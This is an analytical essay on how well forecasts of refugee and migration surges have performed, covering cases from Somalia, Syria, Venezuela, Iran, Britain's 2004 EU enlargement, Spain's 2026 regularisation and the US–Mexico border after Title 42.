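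The geographic scale of a forecast may matter most. Somalia has monthly records of food prices in individual markets, as well as data on rainfall, river levels, vegetation and illness. A national model averages out these local differences, but an agency stocking a camp needs to know which district people will leave and where they will go. Foresight has this weakness, and the Danish Refugee Council says it does worse where fighting is confined to one region.

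Smaller units, however, make false alarms a bigger problem because the events being forecast are rarer. In UNHCR's African grid, more than 90% of the monthly counts are zero. Large displacements are under 0.3% of cases in the grid, while sudden increases were about 3% in the national model, though the definitions differ.

The target can also exclude the people an agency most needs to find. Foresight's target includes only people displaced by conflict, so no improvement to the model would have made it forecast the more than one million people displaced by drought in Somalia in 2022.

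Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz are willing to use input variables that help predict displacement but don't explain it. For example, the price of a taxi between two cities might closely follow the number of people fleeing from one to the other, while revealing little about why they left. Using such a variable is sensible for a warning a few weeks ahead. But the relationship can break for reasons unrelated to displacement, such as a fuel shortage, and a modeller who doesn't know why it held will find it hard to tell when it no longer does.

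Data are often scarcest where a crisis is new. By March 2021, the UN's migration agency had surveyed displacement 120 times in Iraq and five times in the Philippines. Agencies collect more data after an emergency begins, so models have the least data to learn from where a first warning would be most valuable.

### When the conflict forecast is wrong

UNHCR's national model tries to overcome Foresight's dependence on last year's data by using forecasts of conflict. Its output then depends on someone else's ability to predict wars. The link can be written as

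P(surge) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the chance of new fighting, a the chance of a surge if fighting comes, and b the chance if it does not. Suppose a is 50% and b is 1%. If the true chance of fighting is 40%, the risk of a surge is 20.6%. If the conflict forecast puts it at 5%, the displacement model will report 3.5%, even though it understands perfectly how people respond to fighting. An agency that prepares at 10% would do nothing. In this example, about half of every percentage point of error in the conflict forecast passes into the displacement forecast.

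Henningsen acknowledges that relying on conflict forecasts "compounds uncertainty", but found that the forecasts worked better than records of conflict from several months earlier. This is plausible, since old records contain nothing about a war that has yet to start. Training on forecasts also lets the model learn how much weight to give them on average, but this doesn't help when the forecasters miss a particular war.

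Xue, Schincariol and colleagues, in *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events*, ran the same displacement model on recorded and on predicted fighting. The model, called Flee, simulates individuals travelling along a road network from conflict zones to camps and towns. They predicted the fighting with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One version predicted when fighting would first reach each place and, as Flee normally does, assumed that it then continued. The other predicted fighting day by day. The table gives the average relative difference between simulated and recorded displacement, where 0 is a perfect match.

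| War | Recorded fighting | Predicted start of fighting | Predicted daily fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2012 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Burundi, 2015 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| South Sudan, 2013 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Central African Republic, 2013 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

In three of the four wars, the displacement model Flee was more accurate with predicted fighting than with the true record of the fighting. The exception was the Central African Republic, where daily predictions raised the error by about half. Daily predictions may have helped in the other three wars by dropping the assumption that fighting never stops, but the predictions that kept this assumption also gave better results than the record. The most likely explanation is that errors in the predicted fighting happened to offset errors in Flee. Forecasters could not count on that in a fifth war, and a better conflict forecast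 could make a displacement forecast worse until someone corrects the displacement model too.

All four cases are wars that took place. The experiment therefore doesn't test the two errors that would harm an agency most: predicting a war that never comes, and failing to predict one that begins a month after the forecast, as Sudan's did.

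## Syria, Venezuela and Iran, 2024–2026

A forecaster can know that a political shock has happened and still misjudge the migration that follows. Rebels overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, and by early March the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Each time, observers warned that many more people might flee. Asylum applications in Europe fell instead, and the largest movements were between countries outside Europe.

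### Syria after Assad

Few people expected Bashar al-Assad's government to fall, and forecasts of Syrian asylum applications that ignored the possibility would have been far too high. In the first ten months of 2024, Syrian applications in the EU were about 12% lower than a year earlier, which suggested another modest decline. The EU Agency for Asylum's *Latest Asylum Trends 2025* (2026) reports that annual applications then fell by 72%, from 151,000 in 2024 to 42,000 in 2025. The agency's figures also cover Norway and Switzerland. A forecast of no change from 2024 would have been 3.6 times the actual number for 2025.

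Forecasters who knew that Assad had gone did not do much better. The International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, publishes an outlook every January. Its *Ten migration issues to look out for in 2025* (2025) described reliable forecasts of Syrian migration as "virtually impossible". It offered scenarios ranging from stable or slightly declining numbers, through more returns, to a new wave of displacement. None of them suggested that applications might fall by nearly three quarters.

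ICMPD also expected that large and lasting returns would be hard to achieve in 2025, although UN agencies were preparing for 1 million people to return by June. More than 1.4 million Syrians returned from abroad in the first year, mostly from neighbouring countries. The early rate of return predicted this total fairly well. About 195,000 people had returned by mid-January, or 5,000 a day, and at that rate 1.8 million would have returned in a year. That is roughly 30% too high, but the same method would have produced a much larger error for Ukraine.

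Whether the returns will last is less clear. EUAA's mid-year report (2026) cites field research by the International Rescue Committee, which found that people were going back faster than housing, services and jobs could be restored. The report's figure of 3.4 million returns in 2025 includes people who had been displaced inside Syria.

Applications could fall faster than conditions improved because people can postpone a journey immediately. The EUAA thinks many Syrians decided to wait and see. Most European countries had also paused decisions on Syrian claims, so applying no longer offered a quick route to protection. The fall therefore reflects postponed journeys as well as greater safety, and some of it could reverse if the fighting spreads.

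### Venezuela after Maduro

Before the United States acted in Venezuela, researchers had put numbers on what might follow. Guerra and Holba (2025), in *The days to come*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, set out five scenarios two months before the capture of Nicolás Maduro. One assumed no escalation. The other four produced these estimates:

| American action and its result | People displaced | Period | Precedent |
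|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strikes near the border | 3,000–16,300 | 1–2 months | Border clashes in 2021–2022 |
| Strikes, then a brief internal conflict | 1.7–3 million | 1–3 years | Venezuela in 2018–2020; Iraq |
| Strikes, then a long internal conflict | Over 4 million | 3–5 years | Iraq after 2003 |
| Invasion, then stable government | 232,000 | Temporary | Panama in 1989 |
| Invasion, then insurgency | Over 4 million | 5 years | Iraq after 2003 |

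The method applies the share of people displaced in a precedent to Venezuela's population. In Iraq, about 14% of the population had left their homes within five years of the invasion, and 14% of Venezuela's 28.4 million people is 4 million. In Panama the share was about 0.8%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of precedent, and is about 17 times larger with Iraq than with Panama.

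On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Maduro and flew him out of the country. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the government stayed in place. None of the five scenarios describes the president being captured without an invasion or a collapse, so nobody can strictly score the estimates. Colombia sent soldiers and aid workers to its border to prepare for a mass influx, which did not come.

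Conditional forecasts like these are more useful to the government that controls the condition. The White House could use them to compare limited strikes with an invasion. Colombia had to wait to see which one happened, so it also needed to know how likely each was, but Guerra and Holba gave no probabilities.

The Mixed Migration Centre's *Venezuela after Maduro*, written soon after the capture, came closest to what followed. It included the possibility that migration would stay "broadly unchanged" or even decline if the rest of the government remained. But it also included mass returns, selective returns and rapid displacement, again without probabilities, although it described mass returns as less plausible. Because these scenarios covered no change, movement in and movement out, one of them was bound to match the outcome.

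ICMPD's *Ten migration issues to look out for in 2026*, released on 19 January 2026, named two likely scenarios for migration after the capture. In one, Venezuela would follow a pattern similar to Syria's after Assad.

European applications at first seem to support this. The EUAA counted about 8,300 Venezuelan applications in October 2025 and 2,400 in June 2026, a fall of 71%, almost the same as Syria's. The number probably kept falling over the summer. Eurostat's *Asylum applications in August 2026* (2026) ranks Ukrainians fourth among first-time applicants in the EU that month, with 1,475. Venezuelans were not in the top four, so at most about 1,475 of them applied for the first time.

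But the resemblance to Syria is weak. Venezuelan applications were already falling in late 2025, while Maduro was still in power, and two monthly totals are not enough to tell whether his capture sped up the decline. Syria also had a change of regime, whereas sources consulted up to May 2026 for EUAA's *COI Query Response Q19 Venezuela Treatment of Returnees* (2026) reported no significant political change in Venezuela. Spain, which receives about 90% of Venezuelan applications in Europe, was also offering migrants already in the country another way to obtain legal status.

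The applications also provide little information about Venezuelans elsewhere. Colombia hosts 2.8 million of them and Peru 1.7 million. Testing ICMPD's Syrian scenario would require counting Venezuelans who return home from those countries. The Migration Policy Institute's *Post-Maduro, a Measured Approach to Venezuelan Migration Is More Essential than Ever* expected many Venezuelans abroad to wait for a clearer democratic transition before considering return.

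### The Iran warning

The EU Agency for Asylum finished its annual report in February 2026, during nationwide unrest in Iran but before the war. The agency warned that even partial destabilisation of the country, which has about 90 million people, could cause refugee movements "of an unprecedented magnitude", and that displacement of just 10% of the population would rival the largest refugee flows of recent decades. It called this scenario "highly speculative" and dependent on people travelling through Türkiye.

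Ten per cent of Iran's population is 9 million people, well above the 5.7 million Ukrainian refugees in Europe at the end of 2022. But the agency compared displaced people with refugees, and many displaced people never leave their country. If 9 million Iranians left their homes, about 310,000 would become refugees at Ukraine's pre-2022 ratio of internally displaced people to refugees, and about 3.6 million at its April 2022 ratio. Some of these refugees would stay in neighbouring countries.

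The war had begun by the time the agency published the report in March. When journalists asked for a new assessment, the agency replied that "it would be irresponsible to make any hypothetical or predictive statement", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU asylum applications down but Iran concerns mount*. On 11 March, in *Another “refugee crisis”?* for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Neidhardt (2026) judged mass arrivals from Iran unlikely in the immediate future. By then, the UN refugee agency had reported 100,000 people displaced inside Iran within days, or about 0.1% of the population.

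Neidhardt was right about the months that followed. By early July, most people who had relocated inside Iran had gone home. In August thousands were still displaced because of damage to housing and infrastructure, but the UN's migration agency saw no signs of mass displacement. The EUAA concluded that the fighting in Iran and Lebanon had not increased asylum applications in Europe.

The headline 17% fall in all applications in the first half of 2026 is poor evidence for that conclusion. Iranians made only 8,000 applications in 2025, about 1% of the total. If Iranian applications had doubled, that would have added about 4,000 in half a year, while the total fell by about 68,000.

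The August figures are more informative. Iranians were not among the four largest groups that month either, so at most about 1,475 applied for the first time in the EU. Their average in 2025, including repeat applications, was about 670 a month. Iranian applications could therefore have doubled by August, but there had been no mass movement into Europe's asylum system. Frontex also counted fewer crossings through October on the eastern Mediterranean route, which many people take from Türkiye.

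In its January outlook, ICMPD had also forecast that European numbers would stay stable or fall "absent major disruptions". Major disruptions occurred, but the numbers still fell. The result doesn't count as a success for ICMPD because the forecast's condition wasn't met, although the same forecast without the condition would have been correct.

### Where people did move

The war coincided with large movements across two borders far from the EU. The EUAA brings together counts of several kinds:

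| Movement, 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Iran to Afghanistan, 1 March–10 August | 662,000 | Crossings |
| Afghanistan to Iran, 1 March–10 August | 305,000 | Crossings |
| Afghans returning from Iran, start of the war to 4 July | 269,000 | Returns, about 79% of them deportations |
| Lebanon to Syria, to 10 August | 656,000 | Crossings, 98% of them by Syrians |
| Displaced inside Lebanon, 6 August | 353,000 | People (a stock) |
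| Back home in Lebanon by 6 August | 835,000 | People |

One person can cross several times, as in Ukraine, so the total of 1.3 million crossings is not a count of refugees. On the Afghan border, crossings into Afghanistan exceeded crossings out of it by 357,000, but this figure includes traders, travellers in transit and people Iran deported.

Few of these people were Iranians fleeing the war, and the war may not have increased Afghan returns. Iran was deporting Afghans on a large scale long before the first strikes. ICMPD reported that 1.1 million undocumented Afghans returned from Iran in 2024, or about 92,000 a month. The 269,000 returns after the war began average about 65,000 a month. The definitions may differ, but these figures don't show an increase.

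In Lebanon the link with the fighting is much clearer. More than 400,000 people crossed into Syria in the first phase, most of them Syrians who had earlier fled to Lebanon. Only 27% said they intended to stay for good. A forecaster could have expected these crossings from the fighting of autumn 2024, when an estimated 320,000 Syrians and 75,000 Lebanese made the same journey. That was a better precedent than Europe's experience in 2015, because it involved the same people, the same border and the same kind of attack.

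### Was the warning wrong?

Events have not refuted the EU agency's warning that a very large movement "could" follow if Iran became partly destabilised, because the agency gave no probability or deadline. The condition is also vague. If a war with the United States and Israel counts as partial destabilisation, the condition was met and no such movement has followed, but it has not been met if the term requires a breakdown of the state.

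A quiet half-year is still some evidence. Suppose one reader takes "could" to mean a 20% chance of a surge within six months, and another takes it to mean 2%. The quiet that followed had a probability of 80% if the higher estimate was right and 98% if the lower one was. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should now give the higher one a probability of

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 0.45

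That is barely lower than the 50% they started with. A surge would have raised it to 91%. Lowering it to 12% would take about ten independent warnings of this kind, none followed by a surge. Critics who want to show that an agency exaggerates therefore need its whole record of warnings, including the forgotten ones.

There is a good case for issuing such warnings, because under the cost-loss rule even a 2% chance can justify a step as small as updating a contingency plan. The agency also named the country before the war began. Six quiet months are a short test. Neidhardt points out that large-scale Syrian arrivals in the EU came only four years into Syria's war. Aid in the region is also shrinking, which could push people to move on sooner. At the end of June, the UN refugee agency had 17% of the money it needed in Iran and 21% in Lebanon.

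Not giving a probability is also defensible, because a war of this kind in a country of 90 million has few precedents and any number would have been partly a guess. But without one, officials have to guess for themselves, usually with less information than the agency has.

The case against this particular warning is stronger. The agency did not derive the 10% from a model or a precedent. Because 10% of any populous country is an alarming number, the calculation gives no reason to worry about Iran more than about other large, unstable countries. Hürriyet Daily News quoted the warning's phrase "unprecedented magnitude" but omitted its caveat, "highly speculative". By focusing on Iranians who might reach Europe, the warning also drew attention away from the Afghans in Iran, whose position was already precarious.

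These three later cases do not show that political shocks rarely cause surges, just as Syria in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 do not show that they always do. To estimate the base rate, researchers would have to list the shocks before checking what followed each of them.

The agency could have attached probabilities to its warning without claiming to know much. It could, for example, have given a 3% chance of more than 50,000 Iranian applications by the end of 2026, and a 30% chance that Iran would deport more Afghans than in 2025. Officials could have compared those numbers with the cost of preparing, and anyone could have checked them in early 2027.

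## Opening a legal route: Britain in 2004, Spain in 2026

Governments and courts can cause a surge by changing who may legally come, stay or apply. In 2004 Britain opened its labour market to eight new EU countries, and several times more people came than the best-known forecast had suggested. In 2026 Spain offered permits to migrants without papers and received more than twice the applications it expected. A ruling by the EU's top court in October 2024 gave Afghan women already in Europe a reason to apply for asylum again. In all three cases, the new rule changed who could apply or what they could gain, so past behaviour was a weak guide. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another.

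### How the British forecast was built

Ten countries were due to join the EU in May 2004, eight of them in central and eastern Europe. Existing members could restrict workers from those eight for up to seven years. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the economist Christian Dustmann of University College London and four colleagues to estimate how many people would come. *The impact of EU enlargement on migration flows*, published in June 2003, forecast net migration to Britain of 5,000 to 13,000 people a year up to 2010. Its range for Germany was 20,000 to 210,000.

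Britain had too little past migration from the new members to learn from, so the team used migration from elsewhere. The data came from the same thin passenger survey that was still Britain's main source in 2016. The team grouped its answers into nine regions of the world and calculated a net migration rate for each region in each year from 1975 to 2000, which gave 234 rates. Stone, in *Prediction of future migration flows to the UK and Germany*, retraced the rest of the calculation. The model splits each rate into four parts:

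rate = overall average + regional difference + shock for that year + random variation

The new members had no regional difference on record, so the team had to choose one. For the lower estimate they assumed a typical region, and for the higher one a region one standard deviation above the average. They then multiplied by the new members' combined population:

0.0000641 × 76 million ≈ 5,000

(0.0000641 + 0.0001) × 76 million ≈ 12,500

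The 13,000 figure is the second result before Stone rounded it, and it was not a maximum. If regional rates follow a bell curve, about one region in six would lie above it.

Neither line includes wages, distance or the right to work. The team tried adding income per head but dropped it because, in the British data, migration was lower where Britain's income advantage was greater, which made no sense as a causal effect. The forecast therefore treated Poles, who were about to gain free access to a much richer labour market, like an average of people from places such as India, Pakistan and the United States, who had no such access.

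Dustmann and colleagues noticed that the British rates were low because these countries have huge populations. Stone argues that this undermines the whole exercise. Suppose 50,000 people a year come from a country of one billion. Applying the same rate to a population of 76 million gives only 3,800 a year, even if people in the smaller population are far more able and willing to move.

### What the authors and ministers said about it

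The authors asked readers to treat the numbers with "great caution", because the new members might not behave like the countries in the data. They also assumed that Germany and other large EU countries would open their labour markets at the same time as Britain. Dustmann told the House of Lords that this was the general understanding at the time (Select Committee on Economic Affairs, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). The authors warned in the study's summary that some people might choose Britain if Germany kept its restrictions for longer, but added that even in the worst case, migration to Britain was "not likely to be overly large". A minister who read only the summary would have learned that the forecast depended on what Germany did, but would have concluded that this made little difference.

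The Home Office minister Beverley Hughes cited the study in June 2003 when she said that the number coming to work would be "minimal", according to the BBC's *Prof says his '13,000 EU migrants' report 'misinterpreted'*. Some Conservative MPs already worried that Germany would keep its restrictions, and in November Germany confirmed that it would. On 17 November Hughes relied on the study again, telling parliament that the numbers "will not be significant" (Hansard, 2003). In February 2004 she defended it as peer-reviewed (Hansard, 2004). By then the forecast's condition had failed, but nobody had commissioned a new forecast for the situation Britain was in. Only Ireland and Sweden joined Britain in opening fully.

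At least one group, Migration Watch UK (2003), which campaigns for lower immigration, had publicly guessed higher. In July 2003 it called 40,000 a year "more plausible", while conceding that all such estimates were guesswork.

### How many people came

The answer depends on which count is used. *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement in 2004 are Misinterpreted* (Dustmann and Preston, 2014) reports an official net figure of 423,000 for 2004–2012. *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe*, by the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs, gives three counts for 2005–06. *Labour mobility within the EU* (Fic, Holland and colleagues, 2011) estimates how many citizens of the eight countries lived in each older member state from 1997 to 2009, from which the yearly increase can be calculated.

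| Measure for Britain | Period | People a year | Multiple of 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official net migration | 2004–2012 | 47,000 | 3.6 |
| Official net migration | 2005–2006 | 66,000 | 5.1 |
| Official immigration, ignoring departures | 2005–2006 | 84,000 | Not comparable |
| Increase in resident citizens of the eight countries | 2003–2009 | 112,000 | 8.6 |
| Workers registering for a job | 2005–2006 | 216,000 | Not comparable |

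The forecast was of net migration, so it can't be scored against the two rows that ignore departures. Politicians nevertheless spoke of errors of 1,373% and 2,200%. Dustmann and Preston reply that critics confused net with gross migration, and yearly averages with multi-year totals. They are right about that, but the highest forecast was still far below every net figure.

In 2007 Dustmann expected net migration to move closer to the forecast as people went home. He pointed out that about half of the white immigrants who were still in Britain after a year had left within five or six years. Average net migration did fall, from 66,000 in 2005–06 to 47,000 over the longer period, but it stayed well above the forecast.

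The 47,000 is probably too low as well. The 2011 census showed that official statistics had missed around 350,000 net migrants over the decade. Migration Watch UK's *Full Fact On East European Migration Falls Well Short Of The Mark* (2015) attributes most of them to eastern Europe and puts the figure at about 100,000 a year. In *Faulty figures or misinterpretation*, Full Fact agrees that the official figure is likely to be an underestimate, but notes that the correction can't be split by country of origin. The 112,000 is also uncertain, because Fic and colleagues had to fill gaps in the British data from a labour survey.

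### How much of the miss does Germany explain?

Dustmann's defence rests on a passage in the study suggesting that up to a third of the people bound for Germany might come to Britain if Germany kept its labour market closed. He added 33,000, a third of the average German forecast, to the 13,000. The total, 46,000 a year, is almost exactly the official figure.

The study never gave that number, though. Dustmann calculated it after the event, and the forecasts allowed a wide range of results. Combining the lowest forecasts for the two countries gives 12,000, and combining the highest gives 83,000. According to Full Fact, the same passage also described those who would switch to Britain as a "small fraction", and Dustmann called the figure of a third "a ball-park suggestion".

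Even if we accept the third, how much of the forecast's error it explains depends on which figure for actual migration we use. The forecast was 34,000 a year too low compared with the official figure of 47,000, and 33,000 diverted people would explain nearly all of that gap. They would explain only a third of the 99,000 gap if the actual figure was 112,000.

Figures from Fic and colleagues provide a separate check. In 2003, 15% of the citizens of the eight countries living in the older member states were in Britain and 51% were in Germany. Over the next six years, the number living in the older member states grew by about 224,000 a year. The table compares where these additional people went with where they would have gone if the 2003 shares had held.

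| Increase per year, 2003–2009 | With 2003 shares | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34,000 | 112,000 |
| Germany | 114,000 | 22,000 |

So the forecast would have missed about 21,000 of the 99,000 even if nobody had changed destination. The other 78,000, or four fifths, came from Britain's larger share. The restrictions in Germany and elsewhere probably account for no more than that, because migrants had other reasons to choose Britain. Brücker, Damelang and Wolf, in *Forecasting potential migration from the New Member States into the EU-15*, list the English language, flexible jobs, cheap flights and Germany's economic downturn, and say it is hardly possible to separate these causes.

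Sweden is the best evidence that an open labour market was not enough to attract many migrants. It opened its market as fully as Britain did but gained only about 6,000 citizens of the eight countries a year. Greece, Spain, Italy, Portugal and Finland lifted their restrictions in 2006 and saw no clear rise in their shares by 2009. Fic and colleagues conclude that the restrictions clearly diverted people from Germany to Britain and Ireland, but warn against exaggerating the effect.

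The defence is stronger for Britain and Germany combined, where the forecast was 25,000 to 223,000 a year and the actual increase was 134,000. Brücker and colleagues similarly find that most forecasts made before 2004 were about right for the older member states as a whole, while forecasts for Britain were far too low. Dustmann and colleagues' forecasts for the older member states were lower than most. Germany's restrictions therefore explain a substantial part of the British error, but whether that part is a third or four fifths depends on the assumptions. Some of the rest arose because the model left out people's reasons for coming.

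The experience of 2004 did not make the next opening easy to forecast. Dustmann told the Lords in 2007 that he would be on "much more robust ground" in forecasting migration from Romania and Bulgaria, which had just joined, because their people were not so different from Poles or Hungarians. Citizens of the eight countries that joined in 2004 had moved to the older member states at a net rate of about 0.3% of their population a year. At that rate, about 90,000 people a year would have moved from Romania and Bulgaria. According to Fic and colleagues' figures, the number of Romanians and Bulgarians living in the older member states rose by nearly 400,000 a year from 2006 to 2009, mostly in Italy and Spain, though some may have been there already and registered only once they had the right to stay.

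### Spain's half a million

On 27 January 2026 the Spanish government announced it would offer legal status to migrants living in the country without papers. *Stability, for now* (Enrico Headrington, 2026) reports that the government expected about 500,000 people to gain it. Applications opened in April and closed on 30 June. Applicants needed a clean criminal record and, before the end of 2025, had to have either lived in Spain for at least five months or applied for asylum. The permit lasts a year and is renewable. Because the cut-off date came before the announcement, nobody could qualify by travelling to Spain after hearing of it.

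By 15 June the government had received around 900,000 applications, according to Reuters' *Spain receives 900,000 applications in migrant legalisation drive, double expected demand* (2026). The final count was 1,174,978, according to Ara's *The regularization exceeds expectations* (2026). Police estimates were higher than the government's. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The seventh regularisation of undocumented migrants in 40 years* gives a range from the national police's immigration centre, and Brussels Signal's *Spanish regularisation of illegals* (2026) reports a higher internal police figure from February. Spain in English (2026) gives the number of applications in Spain's previous regularisation, in 2005, which can serve as a no-change baseline.

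| Estimate | Number | Compared with applications received |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 500,000 | 57% too low |
| Same as in 2005 | 691,655 | 41% too low |
| Police immigration centre | 750,000–1 million | 15–36% too low |
| Internal police assessment | Up to 1.35 million | Upper limit 15% too high |

The police forecast came closest, and repeating the number from 21 years earlier would have been more accurate than the government's forecast. It is unclear what the government's 500,000 was meant to count. Headrington describes it as the number of people who would get legal status, Reuters as the number of requests, and the Elcano Royal Institute as the number of undocumented immigrants in Spain. The table compares forecasts only with the number of requests.

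### Eligible people, applications and permits

The link between them can be written as

applications = (eligible people × share who apply) + ineligible applicants + duplicates

We can't tell from the total of 1,175,000 applications how many people were eligible. If 1.2 million were eligible and 85% of them applied, the other 155,000 applications must have been duplicates or come from ineligible people. If only 800,000 were eligible and 90% applied, there would be 455,000 such applications. Williamson's *Spain migrant regularisation reaches record 900,000 applications* reports that the Spanish ministry warned its mid-June count might include duplicates.

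Migrants without papers are hard to count because no office registers them as such. Researchers often estimate their number by subtracting permit holders from all foreign residents. The result is much smaller than either total, so a small error in the totals can cause a large error in the estimate. If a country has 7 million foreign residents and 6.2 million permit holders, the estimate is 800,000. If each total is off by 2% in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 264,000, or a third. Such errors can arise because permit files may still list people who have left, and newcomers may not appear in any record.

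Even a perfect count of people without papers would have underestimated applications in Spain, because asylum seekers waiting for a decision could also apply, and the EUAA reports that a substantial number did. The EUAA also describes the applicants as mostly Venezuelan, but IMI Daily's *Spanish Police Project 3 Million Regularization Applicants* (2026) reports that Colombians were the largest group, with nearly 26% of applications. If so, Venezuelans can't have been the majority.

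By 2 July, officials had accepted 609,737 applications for processing, which gave applicants provisional permission to stay and work, but had given final approval to just 11,000, according to IMI Daily. Ara reports that 159,000 people with provisional permits had registered with the social security system by then. An official planning interviews needed to forecast the 1.17 million, while one planning for new taxpayers needed to forecast a number closer to 159,000.

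The government's figure of 500,000 was probably too low even as a forecast of permits, though by much less than as a forecast of applications. To match the number of permits, Spain would have to approve about 43% of applications. In 2005 it approved 83%, a rate that would now mean about 980,000 permits. Spain in English reported that the Global Citizenship Foundation expected only about 60% of applicants to qualify this time, because many would struggle to get the documents in time. That would still mean about 705,000 permits.

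### Afghan women who applied again

In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that being an Afghan woman was enough to qualify for refugee status, given how the Taliban treat women. Many Afghan women already living in Europe had a weaker form of protection. During 2025 they applied again for full refugee status, which gives broader rights, including the right to bring family members. The EUAA found that applications rose mainly in Germany, with smaller increases in Austria and France.

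Meanwhile, first-time applications by Afghans kept falling, and border detections did not increase when repeat applications peaked. An analyst who saw only total applications might have concluded that more Afghans were fleeing to Europe. Asylum offices had more work but no matching need for new beds, since these women already lived in Europe.

Repeat applications were also falling by the first half of 2026, when Afghans made about 39,000 applications of all kinds, 7% fewer than a year earlier. A rise like this tends to end by itself, because a woman who gets refugee status has no reason to apply again. If 40,000 women could benefit and a quarter of those who haven't yet applied do so every three months, there will be 10,000 applications in the first quarter, then 7,500, 5,600 and 4,200. Extrapolating the first quarter over a year would give 40,000 applications instead of about 27,000.

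A forecaster can start predicting a surge like this from the number of people the change would benefit, instead of from past applications. German officials could look up how many Afghan women held a weaker status. Spain had to estimate the equivalent number from incomplete records. For Britain, that number was the whole population of the new member states, about 76 million, so the forecast depended almost entirely on estimating the tiny share who would move.

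## The United States–Mexico border, 2022–2026

Britain and Spain underestimated how many people would respond to a new rule. American officials expected crossings at the Mexican border to surge when the Title 42 expulsion policy ended in May 2023, but crossings fell for the first few weeks.

### Title 42 and its end

In March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), citing the spread of COVID-19, ordered the immediate expulsion of people who crossed the border without permission. The order relied on Title 42 of the US Code, which covers public health. Expelled people had no chance to ask for asylum. Officials had carried out more than 1.7 million expulsions by April 2022, according to the American Immigration Council. Under ordinary immigration law, Title 8, many people who ask for asylum at the border spend years in the United States waiting for a decision.

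On 1 April 2022 the CDC announced that it no longer needed the order and would lift it on 23 May, which gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) seven weeks to prepare. Louisiana and other states sued, and a federal judge blocked the change on 20 May, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *What Happens at the Border After Title 42?* recounts. In November another judge ruled against the order, which would have ended it on 21 December, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold two days before the deadline. In January 2023 the White House said it would let the COVID-19 emergency expire on 11 May, which would also end the order because it depended on the emergency.

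The weeks before the cancelled December deadline gave officials an early indication of how migrants might respond to the order's end. Between early November and mid-December 2022, encounters rose 14%, from just under 7,700 to nearly 8,800 a day, although they usually fall slightly from November to December. These figures come from *Circumvention of Lawful Pathways* (2023), a new asylum rule published in the Federal Register, which labels them weekly, but they match its daily counts. Some migrants were waiting in Mexico for the order to end, but smugglers were already telling customers that the border was open.

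### What the department planned for

An *encounter* is one occasion on which officials stop someone, so a person who tries to cross three times can count as three encounters. In spring 2022, DHS was planning for 6,000, 12,000 or 18,000 encounters a day once Title 42 ended, Texas Public Radio (2022) reported. The lowest figure equaled the daily average for February, according to Government Executive (2022). By late March, encounters had reached 7,101 a day, according to CBS News.

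DHS wrote in its plan that the three figures came from "projections", but a senior official told reporters, "These aren't projections," and called them scenarios to plan against (Michigan Public, 2022). As with UNHCR's figure of 4 million for Ukraine, the same numbers served as forecasts, scenarios and planning figures, with no probabilities attached.

By April 2023 the department was warning of 11,000 encounters a day. Its model combined experts' judgement of new policies and court cases with a statistical forecast based on past encounters, Mexican apprehensions of foreigners and economic data. It produced 68% and 95% probability ranges for each of 33 groups of migrants. Planners used the upper ends of these ranges because staff and facilities take weeks or months to put in place but much less time to withdraw.

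If a 68% range is well calibrated and symmetrical, arrivals will exceed its upper end about 16% of the time. Under the cost-loss rule, preparing up to that level makes sense if an unused place costs about a sixth as much as the harm from a missing one. Preparing up to the upper end of a 95% range, which arrivals should exceed only 2.5% of the time, makes sense if an unused place costs a fortieth as much as that harm. In both cases, arrivals will probably be lower than the level planners prepare for.

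The 11,000 forecast was also conditional on no change of policy and no practical way to remove Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans who lacked valid claims to protection. The department then used the forecast to justify a new policy, so nobody can score it strictly against what happened in May.

An earlier forecast by the model was badly wrong because policy changed. In December 2022 it predicted 273,000 encounters with those four nationalities in the first three months of 2023, or about 265,000 different people. That was about 13 times the actual number, 20,204. On 5 January 2023 the US government extended to Cubans, Haitians and Nicaraguans an arrangement it had announced for Venezuelans in October 2022. It offered them a legal way to enter with temporary permission, known as parole, while Mexico agreed to take back those who crossed illegally. Within 16 days, daily crossings between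 official ports of entry by the three added nationalities fell from 928 to 73.

Only 62,000 people of the four nationalities entered through the parole programmes in those three months, about a quarter of the shortfall. The count of 20,204 also leaves out people who made appointments at official crossings, so more people may have switched to a legal route than entered through the parole programmes. Others may have stayed at home or waited in Mexico.

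### Before and after 11 May

Crossings rose before the deadline and fell after it. The May figures come from WOLA, a human rights research group in Washington, and the April average below is calculated from its data.

| Period | Border Patrol encounters a day |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7,152 |
| 30 days to 10 April 2023 | 5,200 |
| April 2023 | 6,100 |
| 1–11 May 2023 | 8,986 |
| 12–31 May 2023 | 3,520 |

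These numbers cover only people who crossed between official ports of entry. Daily crossings fell from about 10,000 in the last days before the deadline to about 3,000 by 19 May, according to the Times of San Diego (2023). The monthly totals show only a slight decline, with May 8% below April.

### Why crossings fell

The new asylum rule gave some people a reason to cross before Title 42 ended on 11 May. The rule took effect as Title 42 ended and did not apply to people who had already entered. It presumed that most non-Mexicans who crossed illegally were ineligible for asylum unless they had sought protection in a country on the way and been refused. People who used a parole programme or made an appointment through CBP One, a government phone app, were exempt. The government had proposed the rule publicly in February. Title 42 still applied to people who crossed before the deadline, but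 officials could not expel all of them under it.

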